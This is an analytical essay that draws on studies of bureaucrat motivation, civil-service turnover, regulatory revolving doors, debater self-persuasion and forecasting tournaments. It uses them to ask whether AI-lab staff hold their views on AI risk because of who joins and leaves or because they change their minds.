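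An agency should often prefer biased staff. A doctor who cares about patients will work harder to find the right diagnosis, because that is what patients want. An inspector who sympathises with taxpayers has less reason to investigate thoroughly, because a tax cheat wants the inspector to get it wrong, so a hostile inspector may do the job better.

The agency may not get the staff it wants, because only the applicants know how they feel about clients. The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* analyzes a case like the doctor's, where the agency wants people who care. Careful work makes correct decisions more likely but takes effort. People care what happens to clients whether or not they take the job, and they know that if they turn it down, somebody else will do it.

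In a simplified version, let v be the value that a potential applicant places on a correct decision. It is negative for someone who wants clients to do badly. The applicant's gain from taking the job is:

pay advantage + v × (own accuracy − usual accuracy) − cost of effort

Suppose careful officials get 90% of decisions right, careless ones get 60% right, and the usual figure is 75%. The job pays 0.9 units more than the applicant's next best option, and careful work takes 2.7 units of effort. Someone with a v of 15 gains 0.45 by taking the job and working carefully. Working carelessly, someone with a v of zero gains 0.9, and someone with a v of −10 gains 2.4, partly because they prefer less accurate decisions.

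A person with a v of 8 would lose 0.6 by working carefully and 0.3 by working carelessly. They don't care enough to make the effort worthwhile, but they care too much to do the job badly, so they don't apply. In this example only people with a v above 12 or below 6 apply, so the agency attracts both the people it most wants and those it least wants.

Higher pay can remove the gap. If the pay advantage rose to 1.35 and the usual accuracy stayed the same, everyone would apply, so the applicants would be a cross-section of the population. But higher pay doesn't always lead to better work, because it also attracts people who are only there for the money.

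If a frontier lab works like this, it may attract both people who badly want to speed AI up and people who badly want to make it safe, while the mildly concerned stay away. The average belief about risk among its staff could then match the average among other engineers, even though few of its staff held that view. The split should be sharpest where staff have a lot of discretion. The draft predicts no such split at an office that issues driving licences, where employees have few choices and applicants don't much care about the outcome.

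The prediction depends on people caring about results rather than their own part in them. The draft's counterexample is a pacifist who could join an army in wartime and kill fewer people than a more willing soldier would. The model implies that the army should attract pacifists, but it obviously doesn't. Some participants in the experiments by Florian Schneider's team behaved like a pacifist who refuses to join. If most worried engineers do too, a lab will attract enthusiasts but not the people who would restrain them.

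### Discretion as a form of pay

In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask which officials learn their job well and stay in it. Officials in their model are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about pay and effort. A legislature employs one official at a time, over two periods, without knowing which kind it has. It can't pay extra for expertise, and by the second period the official could earn more elsewhere.

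The outcome of a policy, y, depends on what the official chooses, x, and on circumstances, ω:

y = x + ω

The legislature wants y to be zero, while a zealot wants some other value. Officials know ω before choosing x only if they have made the effort to become experts. The legislature limits their discretion by setting D, and x must lie between −D and D.

Suppose ω is equally likely to be 5 or −5, and a zealot wants the outcome y to be 2. With no discretion, x is always zero and y misses the legislature's target of zero by 5. If D is 5, an expert zealot sets x to −3 when ω is 5, which makes y 2, and sets x to 5 when ω is −5, which makes y zero. The average miss falls from 5 to 1 for both the legislature and the zealot, each measured from its own target. The legislature accepts a biased expert because outcomes would be further from its target without the expertise.

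Slackers get nothing out of this arrangement, so they never become experts, and they leave for better pay. A zealot stays if the policy gain is large enough:

gain over an uninformed replacement > pay gap + ζ × gain from an expert replacement

Here ζ is the probability that the replacement is also a zealot, who would become an expert too. In the example both gains are 4 units, so staying is worth 4 × (1 − ζ). Zealots therefore have less reason to stay when more of their possible replacements are also zealots. Staying is worth 3 units of pay if a quarter of the possible replacements are zealots, but only 1 if three-quarters are.

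The model has only two possible results. Either nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after one period, or zealots become experts and stay, making the agency both competent and opinionated. An agency of neutral experts is impossible, because people who don't care about policy have no reason to learn about it. Job security makes the second result more likely, because much of what officials learn is useful only inside the agency, so it is worth learning only if they expect to keep their jobs.

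This suggests that a lab can drive out people who care about its mission by taking away their influence, even if their pay stays the same. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised, and both its leaders left. That fits the model, though they may have had other reasons.

Gailmard and Patty assume that the government doesn't pay more than outside employers. If it did, they note, every official would try to stay, whatever they cared about. Frontier labs don't fit this assumption. An engineer with valuable equity may stay long after losing faith in the mission, and someone who never believed in it may stay too.

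### Who leaves after an election

In early 2017, many news stories described American officials leaving rather than working for Donald Trump. The State Department's senior management team resigned, and the press reported departures from the EPA. The simple prediction is that officials leave when they disagree with a new president.

Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis tested this in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016), using the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They left out political appointees, whom presidents replace anyway, and the armed services departments. They used experts' ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and called an agency mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. They compared departure rates, adjusting for age, education, occupation,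 agency, length of service and local unemployment.

| Career staff | Usual share leaving each year | Change in a president's first year (points) | Change in a mismatched agency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | 8.0% | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Upper pay grades below senior executive | 4.4% | slightly lower | +0.1 |
| All | 6.2% | slightly lower | +0.4 |

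So career staff leave much less often than the simple account predicts. Even among the roughly 7,000 senior executives, who work most closely with the new appointees and have the most influence to lose, a president's first year brings only about 110 extra departures.

Staff just below the senior executives seem to do the opposite and stay, probably because the executives' departures open up jobs they could be promoted into. Departures fell most in the grade directly below the executives. If the same thing happens at AI labs, a worried leader's resignation could make an ambitious deputy more likely to stay, and the deputy's views would then count for more.

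The effect of a mismatch was strongest in a president's first three years and later disappeared. Among senior executives, it reversed in the second term. Bolton and colleagues suggest this may be because those who left made way for people who could work with the administration, which would be selective exit followed by selective entry. They also suggest that appointees may have come to trust the career staff.

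The largest combined effect was in mismatched agencies that were a low priority for the president. Over three years that included a transition, about 25.9% of their senior executives left, compared with 19.8% in the most favourable conditions. If half of the executives in such an agency opposed the president and accounted for all the extra departures, about 32% of these opponents would have left. They would have gone from 50% of the executives to 46% of those who remained, which is a real but modest change for three years of open political conflict.

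The study rated agencies, however, and not individuals. It can't show whether the liberals in a liberal agency were the ones who left.

### The same people under a different president

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied individual employees by matching federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, using names, places and ages. This gave them a party affiliation, or independent status, for almost two million people, about two-thirds of the employees in their data. In fifteen states that don't record party, they relied on a data company's predictions.

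As expected, the share of Democrats among political appointees changed greatly with the president's party, from about 80% under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama to about 30% under George W. Bush and Trump. But appointees held only about 0.24% of positions. Among career civil servants, the share of Democrats was 0.2 of a percentage point lower under Democratic presidents, whereas it would have been higher if civil servants joined or left according to the president's party. The share of Republicans fell slightly over the whole period, whoever was president.

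The method is unusually useful for studying composition because it gives each person one fixed party affiliation, based on voter files from 2014 to 2020, so any change in the party shares must come from a change in who works there. The study can't detect that an official switched parties in 2005, because that person would count under the later party throughout. Only 6% of the matched employees switched between the voter files, but those files cover just six years.

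The matching could also hide some selective exit. Matched employees appeared in the records for an average of almost four years longer than unmatched ones, so the data underrepresent people who left quickly. Spenkuch and colleagues reweighted their sample to correct for differences like this, and their main results held up.

The researchers found no meaningful rise in overall departures around changes of president. Senior executives were again the exception, with more leaving in the last quarter of Obama's presidency. New senior executives were also 5.7% more likely to share the president's party under Democrats and 10.1% more likely under Republicans. These are relative increases, so the effect is small. The researchers suggest that appointees may have favoured their own side, or that well-paid people outside government may have declined to apply when they disliked the president.

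Many officials stay under a president they oppose, partly because a federal career can last thirty years and a president serves at most eight. Some officials also think they can do more good from inside. One senior diplomat quit over Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement but urged colleagues to stay and make things "a little bit better". Miles Brundage made a similar argument when he left OpenAI.

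Officials' disagreement with the president showed up in the quality of their work instead. Spenkuch and colleagues examined about 1.1 million contracts that 15,187 procurement officers had managed outside the Defense Department. They compared each officer's results under a president of the officer's own party with that officer's results under other presidents, so the difference can't be explained by one party having better officers.

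On average, contracts cost 18.6% more than planned. When the officer handling a contract and the president belonged to opposing parties, the overrun was about one percentage point higher, or 6% of the average. This effect was about the same for Democratic and Republican officers, and it came mostly from contracts worth at least $25,000, where an officer's judgement and effort matter more. Officers didn't receive harder contracts or more of them when the other party was in power, and their chances of promotion didn't seem to depend more on politics.

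The researchers think that morale explains the difference. They used 5.6 million responses to a government staff survey, which asked about effort and commitment to the agency's mission. The survey was anonymous and didn't ask about party, so they estimated each person's likely party from their sex, minority status and department. People whose likely party matched the president's reported more effort and identified more with the mission. This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the contract data.

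Worried people at a lab might likewise stay but work with less conviction. A staff survey would show no composition effect, because nobody would have left or changed their views, but the company would get less from them. As with resignations, the consequences would depend on which team they worked on.

According to the abstract of the 2021 working paper by Spenkuch and colleagues, Democrats are the largest group in the federal civil service and are more overrepresented at higher levels. Other observable characteristics explained most of the difference in their career progress, so it could arise without anyone promoting people for being Democrats. Samuel Marks's claim that senior AI staff are more worried could be true for a similarly indirect reason, for example if the worried people happened to have stronger research records.

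Neither study covers 2025, when the second Trump administration offered federal employees pay to resign and dismissed many others. The stability in the earlier data may depend on job protections that those measures strained, so the party balance may have changed since. An offer of pay to resign could also lead different people to leave than an election does. It appeals most to people who are near retirement, can easily find other work or already dislike their new leaders, and only the last group would be leaving because of their beliefs.

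### Between the regulator and the bank

Critics call the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates the revolving door. The usual fear is *capture*, meaning that regulators serve the industry instead of the public. For example, an examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may go easy on it. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) presents the fear of capture alongside a more favourable view, that the possibility of moving helps agencies recruit skilled people.

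Both views involve selection. If banks hire the more lenient examiners, the regulator is left with the strict ones, at least until it hires again. If banks hire the most skilled examiners, the regulator loses expertise, whatever those examiners believe. Neither effect requires anyone to change their mind, though the hope of a bank job could also change how examiners behave while they are still at the agency.

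Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected career histories to see which view fits better. According to Cochrane (2014), they used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former federal and state regulators. Cochrane reads one of their charts as showing that about 10% of these people move between regulation and industry each year.

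The best test uses differences between states in how strictly regulators enforced the rules. More people left regulation when enforcement was intense, and more people joined it too, with the flow out significantly smaller than the flow in. Lucca and colleagues think this contradicts the "quid-pro-quo" explanation, in which regulators trade leniency for jobs and so should move to banks more often when enforcement is weak. They think it fits "regulatory schooling", in which people learn skills at the regulator that are valuable to banks. Those skills should be worth most when banks have most to fear from the rules.

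This supports the idea that employers hire regulators for their expertise over the crudest form of capture, but it doesn't rule out subtler forms. The study measures flows of people, not what individual examiners believed or how they treated a particular bank. An examiner could be strict in general and still go easy on one likely employer. Regulators might also come to favour complicated rules because understanding those rules makes them more employable.

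The evidence that regulators struggle to keep people was clearer. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. Some of the apparent decline may come from the use of CVs as data, since people may omit a short job from 1988 when they write a profile decades later, which would inflate the 88% figure.

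The researchers warn that limiting movement could make it harder to attract talented people. In terms of Gailmard and Patty's model, a ban lowers the pay officials can get elsewhere, so more of them would stay, including those with little interest in the work. It would also discourage applicants who want to keep their options open, which might leave the agency with a larger share of people who are devoted to regulation or have few alternatives. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the agency needs commitment or skill more.

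A government agency that oversees AI would face the same trade-off if it recruited from the labs. It would gain people who know how the models work, but it would also take on whatever outlook the labs had selected for. Hiring only people who had resigned in protest would select for a different outlook, probably with its own blind spots.

### How far the comparison reaches

Federal career staff have strong protection against dismissal, sometimes after a trial period, and they know when the next election could change their agency's direction. AI labs can dismiss people much more easily, and a worried employee has no set date on which the company might change course, so selective exit could be stronger at labs than in the civil service. High pay and equity have the opposite effect by making it expensive to leave. Without comparable data, nobody can say which effect is larger.

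The data exist for agencies partly because the law requires disclosure. BuzzFeed News used Freedom of Information Act requests to obtain most of the personnel files that Spenkuch and colleagues studied, and the researchers filed another request for the final years. The act covers federal agencies but not private companies. Voter files also record employees' political affiliation independently of their employer, but no comparable record exists for beliefs about AI risk.

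Growth is probably the biggest difference between government agencies and AI labs. If newcomers' average belief differs by ten points from that of the people who stayed, replacing 8% of staff in a year, as the senior executive service roughly does, moves the overall average by 0.8 of a point. Tripling in size without losing anyone, as Anthropic roughly did, moves it by 6.7 points. Civil servants' reluctance to quit is therefore weak evidence of how stable the average belief is at a fast-growing lab.

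## Did people change their minds after joining?

The average change of mind among people who stay at a company (d in the arithmetic) has so far been mostly unknown. If d is large at the frontier labs, working there changes what people believe, and hiring and departures explain less of the gap between lab staff and similar people outside. Lab staff could be either more or less worried about risk than those outsiders. Leogao thinks that most people at OpenAI don't take extinction seriously, while several of Anthropic's safety researchers say publicly that AI could kill everyone.

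### Selection, learning and persuasion

Lab staff may see risk differently from outsiders because people with certain views are more likely to join and stay (selection). They may also have learned something outsiders can't know, such as how an unreleased model behaved in a safety test. Or the job may have persuaded them without giving them better evidence, because they have to defend the company's work, own its shares or spend all day with people who agree with each other.

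Learning and persuasion can both change someone's mind, but an outsider should treat them differently. If an engineer became calmer about AI after two years of watching careful tests, other people have some reason to become calmer too. They have no such reason if the engineer became calmer because staying worried would have meant giving up a fortune.

| | New hires in their first week | Long-serving staff | Leavers a year or two later |
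|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already differ from similar outsiders | Believe what they believed on arrival | Still believe it |
| Learning | Resemble similar outsiders | Have moved after seeing particular evidence, in much the same direction on every team | Keep their new view, and outsiders join them once the evidence is public |
| Persuasion | Resemble similar outsiders | Have moved towards whatever suits their job | Drift back towards their old view |

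Long-serving staff are the most useful group for telling learning from persuasion. Capabilities staff have a motive to think the risk is low, while safety staff have a motive to think it is high, because they don't want to have spent their careers on a problem that didn't exist. If persuasion dominates, two teams that started with the same average belief should come to differ. But they could also come to differ because they see different evidence. Someone who tries to make a model misbehave will see more misbehaviour than someone who makes it run faster.

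People who have left are a less reliable guide to whether a job changed their minds, because they can stay persuaded after leaving. Former financial advisers in Canada kept buying expensive funds, but researchers could learn little from this about where they had picked up the habit.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The cleanest study would survey people before they join. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a researcher asks 1,000 machine learning doctoral students what they believe about risk, and 100 of them later take jobs at frontier labs.

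| | Before | Two years later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a lab | 12% | 9% | −3 |
| Did not join | 10% | 11% | +1 |

The recruits started out two points more worried than their peers who didn't join and ended up two points less worried, a relative shift of four points. A critic who saw only a survey from the end might wrongly conclude that labs hire complacent people. Subtracting the peers' change from the recruits' removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as a startling new model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the four-point estimate would have a standard error of about one point, which is small enough to detect a shift of this size but not one of half a point.

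The survey would have to begin early, because someone who hopes to work at a lab may start finding reasons to think it harmless long before the interview. The survey also couldn't separate learning from persuasion, since either could produce the four points. Comparing staff with outside evaluators such as METR might help, because the evaluators see some of the same evidence but hold no equity. If their views shifted as much as the staff's, learning would look more likely.

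People who turned down an offer are a closer comparison group than other students because they passed the same interviews as those who joined. But they may have declined because of their beliefs, as some participants refused harmful work in experiments by Florian Schneider's team. A researcher would need to know their views before the offer, or find people who declined for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's job in another city. Another option is to use interview scores to compare applicants who narrowly passed with those who narrowly failed, since the two groups should be nearly alike except that one got the job.

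Comparing new and long-serving staff is much easier, but selective exit can make the results misleading. In the earlier example, a lab hired 100 people whose risk estimates averaged 10%, and the ninety who stayed averaged 7.8% because half of the worried ones had left. If the work also raised the stayers' estimates by two percentage points, they would now average 9.8%. New recruits averaging 10% would look almost the same, so the survey would suggest that the job doesn't affect people's estimates. The lab could detect the two-point increase by comparing the stayers' current answers with those they gave in their first week. This would still measure only the effect on people who stayed, and the job may have worried the leavers more.

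A survey of leavers should ask about their beliefs when they leave and again later, to see whether they drift back toward what they believed before joining. Most leavers take another job, however, and that job may also affect their beliefs, by giving them new reasons for alarm at a campaign group or the same reasons for calm at a rival lab. The best subjects would be people who left for family or health reasons, but they are harder to find because they rarely make public statements about leaving.

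No frontier lab appears to have published any of these kinds of studies, so the evidence on how easily beliefs change has to come mostly from elsewhere.

### Debaters who convinced themselves

Debating tournaments are a good place to study whether a role changes what people believe, because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, and answered questions just before they spoke. They answered similar questions after the debate, which lasted about an hour.

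One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 poll thought the EU's open-border area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to estimate honestly.

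Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers on the facts differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side favouring the facts that helped it. Their confidence differed by about 6 points. Their donations barely differed, though a clearer gap appeared after the debate.

These gaps separate two groups that moved in opposite directions. At the online tournaments, the judges knew the motions but had no side to argue, and their answers to the factual questions fell between those of the two groups. A typical debater therefore moved by roughly half the gap, or three to four points.

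Schwardmann and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros, but this made no clear difference. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as less experienced ones, but their confidence shifted just as much. On the second day of the online tournaments, about 80% of the shift in factual beliefs remained. Nobody followed the debaters after that. The effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies.

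A shift of three or four points would be large at a lab. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI, all the departures and hiring together moved the average by 0.8 points. But the debaters had more room to move, because they were guessing at facts they mostly didn't know and their answers averaged between 50% and 60%. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% can't lower that estimate by more than five points. The comparison works best for executives, lobbyists and recruiters, since most engineers never have to argue that their employer is safe. The effect on executives could be larger than on the debaters, because they may defend their company for years rather than an afternoon, and with much more than 50 euros at stake.

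The same process could make safety staff more worried, since part of their job is to convince colleagues that a danger is real. Some of the difference Field found between safety researchers and other respondents may therefore have developed at work. Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose own beliefs matched their assigned side. A company that wants persuasive spokespeople may therefore end up promoting believers, as brokerages may have done with optimistic analysts.

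### An account from someone who left

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026; published November 26, updated December 1) is the most direct testimony about persuasion at a frontier lab. Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, later leading a research infrastructure team, and quitting after nearly two years, partly because Zarkesh was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

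In the letter, Zarkesh argues that good intentions can distort judgement. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic "selects for altruistic employees", who believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good. That belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and so to accept compromises on safety when caution might let a rival overtake it. It also gives them a reason to keep thinking badly of rivals, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. Zarkesh adds that people whose identity depends on altruism find it especially painful to consider that their work might do harm, and that they are surrounded by clever, well-meaning colleagues with the same biases. Zarkesh had doubts while still at the company but recognised "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving.

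If this is right, selection and persuasion can't be fully separated, even in principle, because when Anthropic hires altruists, it gets people with an unusually strong motive to believe that their work is good. Employees who cared only about their salaries might have less need to deceive themselves about the value of their work.

In September, Jacob Coxon had made much the same point about distrust of rivals. His agreement with Zarkesh is some evidence, but the two accounts are not independent, because Coxon's post had been famous for more than two months when Zarkesh's letter appeared.

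Zarkesh's views also kept changing after the resignation, over three months that included hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. That fits the prediction that persuasion wears off when someone leaves. But the new acquaintances may have done some persuading too, and anyone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a motive to conclude that leaving was right. Part of the change may also be ordinary learning. The letter describes rivals coming to share many of Anthropic's concerns, and treats OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded measurements of its models as an act of good faith. Someone who had never been biased could trust OpenAI more after that.

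These beliefs are also only indirectly about risk. They are about whether Anthropic does more good than harm and how far it can trust its competitors, and a person could completely change their mind about both while still putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The letter is still useful, partly because Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its safety work and admits to an embarrassing error, which people with a grudge seldom do. It makes one kind of persuasion believable, but it doesn't show how many of the thousands who stayed have experienced it.

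Zarkesh adds that few people have had the same change of perspective because few leave Anthropic. If departures really are rare there, they can't have moved the average view very far, so most of any shift must come from hiring and changes of mind.

### Months of argument with little effect

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, tested whether arguments, rather than a job, could change people's beliefs about risk. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and they had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views".

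The organisers then tried a smaller, more intensive version, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it read, made forecasts and talked to each other, some of them by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

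The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both medians moved by a fifth, but the concerned group's was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

The two groups also agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. In the earlier product T × C, the two groups had nearly the same T, so almost all of their disagreement was about C. This is another reason why we can learn so little about risk beliefs from Anthropic's staff survey.

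The two groups also found no question about the near future whose answer would settle much of their disagreement. One of the best, which should be resolved by 2030, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the original tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither group could fairly ask the other to defer to its record.

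These studies suggest that a lab's staff and its critics won't change many of each other's minds by arguing. They are much weaker evidence about what happens to someone who joins a lab, because the participants kept the same jobs, income and friends throughout. The organisers also picked the 22 people in the second study because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than a new engineer who has never thought about the subject.

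### How often adults change their minds for good

Sociologists have asked the same question about opinions in general. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 General Social Survey questions that the same American adults answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They wanted to know whether people who changed their answers had changed their minds or held the same opinion but answered differently.

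Their method predicts each person's third answer from the first two:

third answer = constant + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If people's answers vary around a fixed opinion, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts it better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1.

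Between the first and second surveys, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. If they had all been switching at random, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third survey. Instead, 147 did, so roughly 18 people, under 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

Most of the questions gave a similar result, and none showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. A model of settled opinions fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and a model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were unclear.

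A lab that surveyed its staff only twice could easily mistake a temporary fluctuation in their answers for a lasting change of mind. An engineer who puts the risk at 5% one year and 15% the next may go back to 5% the year after. Yearly surveys would need to run for at least three years to distinguish the two.

Still, AI labs fit the exceptions rather well. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on prominent public issues such as gay rights, and in behaviour that other people reinforce, such as going to church. Lab staff are often young, AI is constantly in the news, and colleagues can reinforce a belief every day. The method also misses any shift that is the same for everyone. If a lab's entire staff became five points more worried, the constant would absorb the shift, φ would not reflect it, and the staff's views would look settled. Vaisey and Kiley also caution that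 opinions which look settled can still change when circumstances do. They found hardly any lasting effect of private events such as making new friends, but few adults in a national sample will have been through a change as big as joining a frontier lab.

### AI forecasts move faster

Opinions about AI seem to change more easily than opinions about abortion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

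The same people answered both times, so new members can't explain the rise. But the averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level. Each person gave only two answers, so some of this movement is probably random variation. In the same survey, the median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but the survey gives no earlier figures from the panel for comparison. It also didn't measure beliefs about catastrophe.

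*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows named individuals, which also rules out composition effects. Most of them moved their AGI forecasts earlier during 2023 and 2024, several moved theirs later in 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Their definitions of AGI varied, and people who publish several forecasts may enjoy revising them. In 2025, the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecasting site Metaculus both shifted to later dates, which suggests that people inside and outside the labs were reacting to the same news. A researcher who looked only at Amodei could easily have attributed his change to something that happened at Anthropic.

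Even a single conversation may be enough to change someone's mind. Five or six months after the interviews that Field drew on, Vael Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is surprising for a conversation of an hour or less, and hard to reconcile with the 22 people whose views barely changed after eight weeks.

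The results probably differ partly because Gates's question was easier to say yes to. It didn't ask which way the researchers' beliefs had moved or how far, they were answering the person who had interviewed them, and "lasting effect" could mean just thinking about the subject now and then. But many of them were also hearing the arguments properly for the first time, whereas the participants in the 2023 study already had strong views. If that matters, working at a lab should change people's beliefs much more when they arrive without an opinion. Leogao describes many such people at OpenAI. Selection by risk belief also affects them least, because someone who has never thought about the danger can't be attracted or put off by it.

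### When departures change the minds of those who stay

Selection and persuasion can reinforce each other. In the second step of Yudkowsky's account, a lab's remaining staff would become calmer because they heard fewer objections. Employees who are still worried then stand out more and have a stronger reason to leave.

Suppose each person's estimate in the invented firm (30% for the worried twenty, 5% for the rest) is halfway between what they would think on their own and the company's average of 10%. Alone, the worried twenty would put the risk at 50% and the others at zero. When ten of the worried people resign, the average drops at once to 7.8%, as before. The remaining staff then adjust to this lower average, so their estimates fall, which lowers the average again. It settles at 5.6%, with the ten worried people who stayed at 27.8% and everyone else at 2.8%.

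If k is the weight that people give to the company's average, the eventual fall is:

immediate fall ÷ (1 − k)

A fall of 2.2 points becomes 4.4 if k is one half, and 2.8 if k is one fifth. In the first case, the decomposition would correctly attribute half of the fall to changes of mind, but none of those changes would have happened if the ten had stayed. Hiring a few worried people could likewise raise the average by more than adding their own views would.

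Nobody has measured k at a lab, but the 2023 study hints that it isn't zero. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign of how much beliefs depend on social groups. Participants hardly changed their views in response to their opponents, but they apparently expected to change them if their peers did.

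The debating experiments give a more mixed answer on whether losing objectors matters. After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more arguments against their own position, but the gap created by their assigned roles was about as wide as before. If objections have so little effect, a lab's staff may believe much the same things without them. But the debates narrowed the gap in factual beliefs between people with different politics from 4.6 points to 1.4, and the debaters were often arguing against their own political side. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when something keeps reinforcing it. A worried colleague may therefore be unable to change the mind of an executive who defends the company in public every week, but an engineer who has never had to take a side could still learn something from that colleague.

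A lab could test whether departures change the beliefs of those who stay by studying worried employees who leave for reasons unrelated to risk, such as illness or a move abroad. If their closest teammates became calmer over the following year and similar teams did not, the departures would have changed the teammates' minds as well as reducing the number of worried employees.
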